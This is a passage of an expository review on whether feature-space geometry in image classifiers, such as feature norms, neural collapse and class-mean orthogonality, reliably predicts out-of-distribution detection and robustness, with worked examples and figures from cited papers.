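# Is feature-space geometry in classifiers a reliable guide to out-of-distribution behaviour?

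## What is feature-space geometry, and what could it predict?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, truck or aeroplane. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass a picture through a series of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The list that enters the final layer is the picture's feature vector. In ResNet-18, a small network common in research, it has 512 entries. Treating those entries as coordinates makes each picture a point in a 512-dimensional space and a dataset a cloud of points. Feature-space geometry is the shape of that cloud: how far the points lie from the origin, where the centre of each class is, and how widely the members of a class scatter around it.

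Feature-space geometry matters because a classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it has learned. A network that has learned ten kinds of object will label a chest X-ray as one of the ten, and it may do so with high confidence, as Liang, Li and Srikant noted in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). Such images may end up in unusual parts of the feature space, in which case geometry could help detect them. Some networks may also arrange their features in a way that holds up better when conditions change, and measurements on familiar data alone might identify those networks. These two possibilities are separate, so evidence for one may have no bearing on the other.

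### From features to a class

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes a classifier as two parts in sequence, as does most work on the subject. The feature extractor, which contains nearly all the layers, turns the picture into its feature vector h. The final linear layer stores a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k (a single number) for each class k. To compute the logit for class k, it multiplies h by w_k entry by entry, adds up the products and adds b_k. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

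Multiplying two vectors in this way gives the same number as multiplying their lengths by the cosine of the angle between them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this to split the logit into its parts:

logit_k = ‖w_k‖ × ‖h‖ × cos(w_k, h) + b_k

Each class has its own weight norm ‖w_k‖ and bias, which are fixed after training. The feature norm ‖h‖, the Euclidean length of the feature vector, depends only on the picture. The cosine measures how closely the direction of the picture's feature vector matches that of the class's weight vector, from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they point in opposite directions.

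Biases aside, the feature norm scales every class's logit by the same factor, so it changes the margin between classes, and with it the network's confidence, but not which class wins. The network turns logits into probabilities with the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. In an example with three classes and no biases, the weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, and a picture's features lie 20 degrees from the first vector. The three cosines are 0.94, −0.17 and −0.77. With a feature norm of 1, the softmax gives the first class a probability of 66%. With a norm of 5 and the same direction, the probability is 99.6%.

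Nguyen and colleagues tested how well trained networks can choose a class from direction alone. They removed the biases and rescaled every weight vector and feature vector to length 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, one network's accuracy fell from 94.84% to 94.82%. The largest drop among the four networks they tried was about 0.4 percentage points. The length of the feature vector therefore has almost no effect on which class the network chooses, so it could carry other information. Experiments are needed to show whether that information includes how familiar the input is.

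### Class means and neural collapse

The class mean, μ_k, is the average of the feature vectors of all the training pictures in class k. If the classes are equally large, the average of the class means is the global mean, μ_G. The centred class mean, μ_k − μ_G, is the position of the class relative to the centre of all the feature vectors.

Two matrices describe the spread of the features. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_k)(h − μ_k)ᵀ over all training images, and it measures how much features vary around their own class mean in each direction. The between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of (μ_k − μ_G)(μ_k − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes, and it measures how much the class means vary around the global mean. Their sum is the total covariance of the features.

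Papyan and colleagues measured these quantities in 480 networks. They used three families of architecture (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven datasets, from handwritten digits up to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept training long after the networks classified practically every training picture correctly. During that late phase four things happened together, which they named neural collapse:

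- NC1, variability collapse: the features of each class gather at their class mean, so that Σ_W shrinks towards zero.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF): the centred class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, with the angles as large as they can be.
- NC3, self-duality: each weight vector w_k lines up with the centred mean of its class, up to a common scale.
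- NC4, nearest class centre: the linear layer's decision comes to match the simple rule of choosing the class whose mean is closest.

With three classes, a simplex ETF is three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The angle follows from centring the class means, which makes them add up to zero. C arrows of equal length with the same angle between every pair add up to zero only if the cosine of that angle is −1/(C − 1). For three classes the cosine is −1/2, which gives 120 degrees. The angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes and just over 90 degrees for ImageNet's thousand.

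The usual measure of the first property has the same name as the property:

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, used in place of the ordinary inverse because C centred means span at most C − 1 directions and Σ_B is zero in all the others. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) explains the formula as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, in which the spread within classes is the noise and the spread between them is the signal. A lower value therefore means stronger collapse. If the arrows in the three-arrow picture have length 3, and each class scatters around its mean with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions of the plane, NC1 is 0.148. Halving the scatter lowers it to 0.037. Doubling every feature vector, which also doubles the scatter, leaves NC1 unchanged. NC1 therefore doesn't depend on overall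 scale, whereas the feature norm mostly measures scale, so a network can change a great deal on one measure without changing on the other.

Ordinary off-the-shelf networks show partial collapse because, as Liu and Qin (2023) stress in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, the trend begins early in training. Stronger collapse does not guarantee a better classifier, even on familiar kinds of images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse on training images does not carry over to test images, and gives several settings in which stronger collapse on the training set went with worse test performance. Papyan and colleagues' original results were also mixed. Test accuracy rose during the late phase of training in 18 of their 21 pairings of dataset and architecture, and the median gain over all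 21 was about a third of a percentage point. It fell in the other three, including from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet on ImageNet.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same statistical source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) sorts OOD inputs along two axes, covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the images change but the relation between image and label does not, so a blurred or cartoon dog is still labelled a dog. Under semantic shift, that relation changes, in practice because new classes appear, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an aeroplane. The paper's formal definition of semantic shift holds the distribution of images fixed, which is hard to reconcile with real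 pictures, since new classes bring new images. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) allows images and labels to change together, which fits the experiments better.

Inputs also vary in how unfamiliar they are. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers about 40 detection methods, separates near-OOD from far-OOD test sets. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets include CIFAR-100, which comes from the same source and shows similar everyday objects from other classes. The far-OOD sets include digits, textures and scenery. ImageNet's thousand classes cover too much for similarity to be a useful criterion, so the benchmark sorts its ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. This is practical, but it means that detectors' worse performance on near-OOD data for ImageNet partly reflects how the sets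 were sorted.

The right response depends on the kind of shift. A classifier should still label the blurred dog "dog", but it should refuse to label the aeroplane. Wang and colleagues point to a tension between classifying well under covariate shift and detecting that shift. If blur barely changes a picture's features, the classifier still works well, but a detector that uses those features has little evidence of the blur.

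Researchers use "out-of-distribution" in different ways, which makes results easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues count the blurred dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still one of the classifier's labels. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) describes detection methods as typically working under shifts that preserve the label, but OpenOOD's standard tests use new classes.

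### Recognition, confidence and accuracy

"OOD behaviour" can mean at least three things. One is recognition, or OOD detection, which concerns whether some score computed from the network separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A detector rejects an input when its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

Another is confidence, the probability that the softmax assigns to the predicted class. Confidence is closely related to recognition because it is also the simplest detection score, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced as a baseline for comparison. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, observe that doubt about which label to assign differs from doubt about whether any label applies. A classifier of cats and dogs may have low confidence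 on an ordinary picture of an animal that looks a bit like both, and high confidence on an aeroplane that happens to share whatever features it uses to tell the two apart.

Another out-of-distribution behaviour is accuracy, which we can measure directly under covariate shift because the old labels still hold. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hazratian and Zia, 2026) reports a network with 95.3% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, 88.5% on CIFAR-10.1, another test set with the same ten classes, and 76.4% on pictures with heavy artificial corruption.

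Under semantic shift the classifier has no correct answer to give, so researchers test its features instead. They freeze the feature extractor, replace the final layer with a new linear classifier, and train that classifier on labelled examples of the new classes. Alain and Bengio introduced this tool, called a linear probe, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). High probe accuracy means that the features hold information about the new classes in a form that a linear layer can use, but the original classifier may still not handle those classes sensibly.

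### One input or one model

One claim about geometry, the per-input claim, is that a single feature vector can be unusual enough to justify rejecting the image that produced it. Evidence for it comes from using one network to score many images, some familiar and some not. The score might be the feature norm, the angle to the nearest class mean, or a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the training features vary in each direction.

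The per-model claim is that the geometry of familiar data predicts how well a whole network will perform after a shift. Testing it requires many networks, with one measurement and one outcome for each. Chou and colleagues define a marker as a function that takes a trained network and its ID data and returns a single number. For example, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and asked which markers predicted linear-probe accuracy on the classes of CIFAR-100. Such markers would be useful because networks trained with different settings can have nearly identical ID accuracy but markedly different OOD performance, as theirs did. Hazratian and Zia make a narrower claim. Their score ranks checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different moments in one training run, by likely accuracy under covariate shift. They do not offer it as a way to compare unrelated models.

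Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. A marker gives one number per network, the same for every picture, so even a marker that ranked a hundred networks perfectly could not identify which inputs are unusual. A detector may also work equally well on two networks when one of them classifies blurred pictures more accurately. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan measured both detection and generalization, and found that they moved in opposite directions as neural collapse grew stronger (*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, 2025).

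Feature norms show why a finding about pictures within one network can't be assumed to hold between checkpoints. Wang and colleagues found that, within a network, familiar pictures tend to have longer feature vectors (larger norms) than unfamiliar ones. Hazratian and Zia compared checkpoints and found that those with longer features were less accurate under shift, with a rank correlation of −0.91, where −1 would mean that the two measures put the checkpoints in opposite orders. Both findings can be true, because norms and accuracy may both change as training goes on, which has nothing to do with how one picture compares with another inside a finished network.

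### Scoring a detector

Papers on the per-input claim mostly report two metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen ID input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

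Suppose a detector scores 20 familiar pictures and 5 unfamiliar ones, giving higher scores to pictures that look more familiar. Eighteen of the familiar pictures score 8 or more, one scores 5 and one scores 2. The unfamiliar pictures score 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. The familiar picture has the higher score in 94 of the 100 possible pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar picture, so the AUROC is 0.94. To accept 95% of the familiar pictures, which is 19 of the 20, the detector must accept everything that scores 5 or more. It then also accepts two of the five unfamiliar pictures, those that score 6 and 7, so the FPR95 is 40%.

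Real detectors can also have a high AUROC and a poor FPR95. Liang and colleagues tested softmax confidence on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using cropped pictures from another dataset as the unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 0.953, but at the FPR95 threshold the detector still accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar pictures.

The meaning of FPR95 also depends on which class counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so the similarly named figure in OpenOOD is the share of *familiar* inputs that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With the 25 pictures above, catching 95% means catching all five unfamiliar pictures, which requires rejecting everything that scores 7 or less. That includes two of the 20 familiar pictures, so the figure is 10% instead of 40%. The AUROC is 0.94 under both definitions.

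Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, though this matters a lot in practice. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% will reject about 60 of them along with 495 familiar inputs, so roughly nine in ten rejections will be false alarms.

### What "reliable" would require

A good score on one network and one pair of datasets is a weak basis for trusting a method. Zhang and colleagues found no method that came out ahead on every benchmark, and some of the reversals are large. One method they tested uses geometry directly, by measuring the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours among the training features. On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.880 for softmax confidence. On those for ImageNet, with a larger network, it did worse than softmax confidence, with 0.711 compared with 0.760.

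A reliable geometric signal has to hold across architectures and training recipes, because the same architecture can learn quite different features depending on how long and with what settings it is trained. It also has to hold across kinds of shift, or at least have a clearly stated scope. A score that flags digits and textures as out-of-distribution may miss a new breed of animal. The corresponding test for the per-model claim is whether a marker chosen using one set of networks still correctly ranks networks that weren't used to choose it.

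The signal must also be usable without examples of the unfamiliar inputs, because nobody knows in advance what those will be in deployment. Many published detectors don't strictly meet this condition. Liang and colleagues chose two settings of their method using 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset they then tested on, although they add that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little. Liu and Qin tune their detector on images of random noise, which anyone can generate. Chou and colleagues compute their markers from ID data alone.

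## Do unfamiliar inputs produce smaller features?

Wang and colleagues found that unfamiliar pictures tend to have shorter feature vectors. This suggests a detector that needs little computation and rejects any picture whose feature norm is too small. The pattern is common, but it fails in some networks, and some very strange inputs produce unusually long features. The proposed explanations help predict when each happens.

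### How the signal could fade

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trace the effect through the layers of the network. A typical layer multiplies its input φ by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a simple function σ. The usual choice for σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

next features = σ(Wφ + b)

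At each layer, the features of the training pictures mostly lie along a few of the hundreds of available directions. Training aligns W with those few, so W responds most strongly to features that point along them. An unfamiliar picture's features overlap less with these directions, so Wφ is shorter. The next layer then receives a weaker signal and may weaken it again.

Suppose W leaves the first of two directions unchanged and sets the second to zero. A familiar image with features (5, 0) keeps its feature length of 5. An unfamiliar image with features (3, 4) also starts at length 5, but W reduces it to 3. If two more layers each shrink it by the same 40%, its length falls to 1.8 and then to about 1.1.

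The biases are the same for every picture, so they make up more of the output as the signal fades. If the signal vanished, the network would give every picture the same answer. Kang and colleagues propose that this answer is close to the *optimal constant solution*, the single prediction that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, this solution gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, such as 10% for each of ten equally common classes. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) reports that bias terms drive linear and convolutional networks towards this solution early in training.

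### Testing the explanation

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. They tested the networks on corrupted photographs, sketches, clip art, skin images from patients in other countries, and other data to which the original labels still applied. These are covariate shifts, so the results do not directly cover new classes.

The experiments used three training losses. Some networks learned to classify in the usual way, some learned to predict the reward for each possible answer, and the rest learned to predict a continuous quantity, such as a person's age, along with a margin of uncertainty.

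To measure how far each test set was from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart and averaged the probability it gave to the right answer on the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not distinguish them, and 1 means it did so perfectly. They acknowledge that the score can mislead, because a test set containing only one kind of training picture would be easy to distinguish even though nothing in it would be new to the network.

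As this score rose, predictions moved closer to the constant solution under all three losses. The networks that predicted their own uncertainty are the strongest evidence. A general shrinking of outputs could explain why classifiers become less confident, but not why these networks predicted *more* uncertainty as the shift grew, as the constant solution requires. The Amazon result is weaker evidence because the shifted test set contained only reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions closer to the constant.

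They then examined a four-layer network shown increasingly rotated handwritten digits and a ResNet-20 shown increasingly noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. In the later layers, the average squared length of Wφ fell as the rotation or noise increased, and the drop was larger in deeper layers. The share of each feature vector that lay along the main directions of W also fell. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero so that only the biases determined the output, the output closely matched the constant solution. The same trends appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

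Kang and colleagues found similar trends in feature size whether networks used batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither, with everything else kept fixed. They tested this because normalisation layers, which many networks contain, rescale features and so might undo the shrinkage. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using averages collected during training, while layer normalisation rescales each input's features using their own mean and spread.

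Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis covers the simpler case of deep ReLU networks with two classes, no biases and infinitesimally small training steps. Such training favours weight matrices that respond to very few directions, close to one per layer when the network is deep and wide. They proved that a network which fits its training data well must give familiar inputs long features on average. They also proved that every layer has a single important direction, and that the network's final output will be small if unfamiliar features have almost no component along it. They did not prove that unfamiliar features meet this condition, but the layer-by-layer measurements support that hypothesis.

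When the final layer had a bias, the value of that bias depended only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It therefore matches the constant solution only if those examples have roughly the same balance of classes as the whole training set.

Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. The first involves adversarial inputs, which are pictures with small changes calculated to make the network fail. Adversarial digits produced longer features than ordinary digits at every layer, and predictions further from the constant. The second is a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces shortened its features, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values across the picture, lengthened them and raised the predicted age. Kang and colleagues guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Both exceptions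 fit the proposed mechanism, because a very unfamiliar picture can still contain what the weights respond to.

### What shorter features do to confidence

Consider a classifier with three classes and no biases that gives a familiar picture logits of 6, 0 and 0. If only the feature norm shrinks, confidence falls as follows:

| Feature norm | Logits | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 |
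| Half | 3, 0, 0 | 0.909 |
| One quarter | 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 |

Halving the feature norm lowers confidence by less than nine percentage points, so a detector that measures the norm directly can pick up a change that is mostly hidden in the softmax output.

The reversion to the constant solution is far from complete on real pictures. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10. It was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test pictures and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whereas the constant solution would give 10%. Confidence didn't fall steadily as inputs became less familiar. It was 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise, which looks much less like the training data than CIFAR-100 does.

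Even complete reversion would not always produce low confidence. If 80% of the training pictures are cats, a network that reverts to the constant solution will be 80% confident in "cat". Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training task so that the constant solution is cautious. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5, so a network that reverts to average rewards will abstain. Their reward-predicting networks did abstain more often as the shift grew, while standard classifiers almost never abstained.

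### The norm as a confidence score

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, connect norm and confidence more directly. They use the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the features, which is large when the Euclidean norm is large. They then build a second classifier from the first by replacing each weight between the features and the classes with +1 or −1, according to its sign.

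With features (3, 2, 0), a class whose weights have signs (+, +, −) gets a logit of 3 + 2 − 0 = 5, which equals the ℓ1 norm, while a class with signs (+, −, +) gets only 1. No class can score more than the norm, and a class reaches it when its weights are positive for all the active features. Training pushes the correct class towards that arrangement, so for familiar pictures the norm comes close to the hidden classifier's top logit.

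This explains why the norm works when confidence works, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar pictures must have short features. Park and colleagues derive that only by assuming that the hidden classifier's top logit is small on unfamiliar pictures. The norm can also fail where confidence fails. On texture images, which clearly differ from ImageNet's photographs, a modified norm had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.955 for Mahalanobis distance. Park and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence far from the training data.

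The link to confidence also means that an unusually long feature vector need not be a warning sign. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) point out in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* that a detector that looks for improbable features could reject a perfect picture of a cat because its feature norm is exceptionally high.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the classes must be meaningful for the feature norm to separate unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with the real labels, random labels, a separate label for every picture, or one label for all of them. The norm separated unfamiliar pictures from the training pictures whenever the labels made the network tell pictures apart, even if those labels were random. But with random labels, the separation did not carry over to new CIFAR-10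 pictures, so a large norm can be a sign that the network has memorised a particular picture. The separation extended to new pictures of familiar things only when the network had learned from groups of related pictures.

### Features that stay where they started

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave an earlier explanation, based on how features move during training, in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They observed that the features of unfamiliar inputs gather near one point. Before training, a network with random weights places almost all inputs near that point, and training pulls the features of the training examples away from it. Each update also moves the features of other inputs, by an amount that depends on how similarly their features and those of the training examples respond to changes in the weights. The features of inputs unlike the training data therefore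 barely move.

Huang and colleagues estimate the point by averaging the features of random-noise images, then score a picture by the distance of its features from that point. This distance equals the feature norm only if the point is at the origin. If the point is at (2, 2), an unfamiliar picture with features at (2.1, 2) is only 0.1 away but has a norm of 2.9, while a familiar picture with features at (0, 2) is 2 away and has a norm of 2. Distance from the point ranks the two correctly, but the norm reverses them.

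For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, Huang and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.899 for softmax confidence. For one trained on web photographs of celebrities and tested against faces from video, the figures were 0.867 and 0.600. The method combines distances from every layer and tunes the combination on 1,000 pictures from each unfamiliar dataset, so these results don't isolate the penultimate features. Huang and colleagues also restrict their observation to inputs "with bounded norms", and this condition matters a great deal.

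### Why very distant inputs can have long features

Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become almost certain about nearly any input if one multiplies it by a large enough number. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit for class k is

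logit_k = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed. One class has the largest v_k · x, barring exact ties, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to α. If its lead over a single rival is 0.1α, the network's confidence is 52% at α = 1, 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100. The proof requires that no two classes have the same v_k within a region, which is almost certain to be true of a normally trained network.

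The logits are a fixed linear function of the penultimate features, so they can grow without limit only if the features do too. The theorem therefore implies that some inputs very far from the training data have very long feature vectors.

This is compatible with the results of Kang and colleagues because the two groups moved away from the data differently. Kang and colleagues changed what the pictures showed while keeping the inputs within a normal range, and their theory applies only to inputs of bounded length. Hein and colleagues kept the input's direction fixed and increased its size. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the features by ten, so if a strange picture's features are a fifth of the usual length, they become twice the usual length, even though they overlap with the weights as poorly as before.

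Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. But the scaling needed in practice can be modest. For random noise, the median factor that produced 99.9% confidence was 8.1 for their CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for their handwritten-digit network. When they then reduced pixel values above the maximum to the maximum, the CIFAR-10 network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, this step sets about 88% of the colour values to the maximum, which leaves a valid image, mostly white with coloured specks, that looks nothing like the training data. Keeping pixel values within the permitted range therefore doesn't guarantee low confidence.

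More recent work examines which networks are prone to runaway outputs. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses small experiments and a theory of very wide networks to argue that standard networks "explode" outside the training domain and that a single layer-normalisation step prevents this. Batch normalisation gives no such guarantee, because its scaling is fixed once training ends. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that provably dominates the original classes far from the data.

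*Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts the findings of Kang and colleagues as a counterexample to the idea that networks diverge on distant inputs. It limits that idea to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, partly because softmax probabilities cannot diverge. They can still approach 100%, which is the problem Hein and colleagues identified. The paper also argues that reverting to a constant is in some respects more dangerous than diverging, because people are less likely to question a plausible answer.

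### The choice of layer

Detectors usually measure the feature norm at the penultimate layer, but this isn't always the best place. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) studied a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Unfamiliar pictures strongly activated its last block (a group of layers), so their norms overlapped with those of familiar pictures. Norms from one block earlier separated unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones much better.

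To choose a block without using unfamiliar data, Yu and colleagues cut each training picture into nine squares and shuffled the squares. They then picked the block whose norm was largest for the original pictures relative to the shuffled ones. This was the second-to-last block for ResNet-18, the third-to-last layer for VGG11, and the last layer for the larger VGG16.

The resulting detector worked well on some datasets and poorly on others. With VGG11, its FPR95 was 8.8% on house numbers, compared with 68.1% for softmax confidence. On one set of resized indoor and outdoor scenes, its FPR95 was 71.2%, compared with 70.2% for softmax confidence. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to visual complexity. Simple pictures activate few filters at any depth before the last block, while complex ones strongly activate the early layers, which respond to edges. A network needs enough deep layers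 to reduce that activation when the picture contains no familiar object. A small norm may therefore indicate a simple picture, whether or not the picture is unfamiliar.

The order of operations within a block also matters. Moving batch normalisation ahead of the convolution in ResNet-18 reduced the average FPR95 from 25.7% to 21.0%, and the FPR95 on photographs of places from 62.5% to 49.3%.

Park and colleagues found that deeper layers worked better in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, whereas Yu and colleagues preferred an earlier block for the same architecture and dataset. But Park and colleagues trained their network differently, adding a projection head (a small extra network on top of the usual features) and comparing pictures with classes by direction alone. The best layer depends on how the network is trained as well as on its architecture.

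Neighbouring layers can also give very different results. In the projection head of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the ℓ1 norm of the hidden layer had an AUROC of only 0.580, little better than guessing. The Euclidean norm of the head's output, one step later, had an AUROC of 0.841. Dividing the hidden layer's norm by the number of active features raised its AUROC to 0.923, because familiar pictures activated fewer features. But in a ResNet-50 without a projection head, the same correction reduced the AUROC at the penultimate layer from 0.871 to 0.863. Even the uncorrected norm, the better of the two, had an FPR95 of 44.7%.

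Most of these tests used a few convolutional networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) ran experiments on 44 ImageNet models and report that the tendency towards smaller norms "does not hold generally". They note that much of the earlier evidence came from simple networks trained for a very long time.

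## Does the arrangement of class means determine where unfamiliar inputs land?

In networks where the length of a feature vector is a poor guide to whether an input is familiar, its direction might be a better one. Neural collapse gives the class means a regular arrangement, so several researchers have proposed that unfamiliar inputs will stand out because their features don't fit that arrangement. The strongest version of this proposal is that those features are at right angles to every class mean.

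### The orthogonality proposal

Ben Ammar and colleagues call this ID/OOD orthogonality, or NC5, and add it to the four properties of neural collapse. They average the feature vectors of a whole OOD dataset into a single vector, μ_OOD. They then propose that, as training continues,

cos(μ_c, μ_OOD) → 0 for every class c

A cosine of zero means a right angle. To track progress towards it, they average the absolute value of the cosine over all classes.

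They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 for 350 passes through the data and a vision transformer (ViT), which treats a picture as a sequence of patches, for 6,000 steps. They saved copies of each network during training and measured the average cosine on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of house numbers. The average cosine fell during training in both networks and ended much lower in the ViT.

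The ViT had already trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, so many of the objects in CIFAR-100 were probably not new to it. But a ViT trained only on CIFAR-10 showed the same trend, with a slightly higher final value, although it classified only 72% of pictures correctly. When Ben Ammar and colleagues adapted a pre-trained ViT to ImageNet, the cosine for the worst OOD dataset started at about 0.2 and fell only slightly.

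### NECO

Ben Ammar and colleagues built a detector, NECO, on this observation. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training features vary most, and keep the first d of them. If P projects a feature vector h onto those directions, the score is

NECO(h) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

This score is the length of h's projection onto the main ID subspace divided by the length of h. It is 1 when h lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 when h is at right angles to it.

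An accompanying theorem states that under NC1, NC2 and NC5, the *average* OOD feature scores 0, while familiar inputs score above 0. The published proof assumes that perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular after projection, which is not always true. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both project to 1 on the first axis. The result about the average still holds if features are projected onto exactly the subspace spanned by the class means, because a vector perpendicular to all the class means has no component in that subspace.

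For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, NECO did better than softmax confidence. With ResNet-18, NECO's AUROC was 0.866 on CIFAR-100 and 0.959 on house numbers, while softmax confidence scored 0.851 and 0.921. With the ViT, the improvement was small because softmax confidence already averaged 0.990, and NECO averaged 0.994. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, NECO did worse, scoring 0.703 against 0.754 for softmax confidence.

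The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because there the detector multiplies the ratio by the network's largest logit. Ben Ammar and colleagues justify this by saying that a transformer's penultimate layer needs calibration, and that 768 features are too few for a full simplex ETF with 1,000 classes. They also tested each part separately, with these average AUROCs over five OOD datasets:

| Network | Largest logit alone | Ratio alone | Product |
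|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| Swin v2 | 0.768 | 0.783 | 0.806 |
| DeiT | 0.759 | 0.601 | 0.774 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.695 | 0.719 | 0.789 |

Swin v2 and DeiT are also transformers. The product is best in every row, so the ratio adds information that the logit lacks. But alone, the ratio beats the largest logit in only two of the four networks, and it is much worse in DeiT. Liu and Qin ran NECO on OpenOOD with two ResNets. On ImageNet, NECO's average AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.816 for softmax confidence. On CIFAR-10, NECO and softmax confidence had almost equal AUROCs (0.900 and 0.898), but NECO's FPR95 was worse (49.5% compared with 37.2%).

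The choice of d also weakens the link between these results and the class means. Ten class means span at most ten dimensions, but the best d for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 was 130 against CIFAR-100 and 250 against house numbers, out of 512. NECO's subspace therefore included many directions unrelated to the arrangement of the means. Ben Ammar and colleagues also chose d separately for each OOD dataset to minimise FPR95 on it, which is impossible in deployment. They report that performance changes little once d is large enough, and suggest keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance in the training features, which requires no unfamiliar data.

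### What the average hides

All four properties of neural collapse concern the training examples and the final layer's weights. Two networks could produce the same features for every training image and still place an unfamiliar image in different positions. NC5 therefore doesn't follow from those four properties and has to be tested separately. It also describes only the average OOD feature, whereas a detector has to classify each image individually.

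Suppose a feature space has three dimensions and the class means lie in the plane of the first two. Half of the unfamiliar pictures have features (3, 0, 1) and the other half have (−3, 0, 1), allowing negative features for simplicity. Their average is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to every class mean, so NC5 holds perfectly. But each picture's feature vector has a squared length of 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, of which 9, or 90%, lies in the plane. Every picture therefore has a NECO ratio of √0.9, or about 0.95, even though the ratio for their average is 0.

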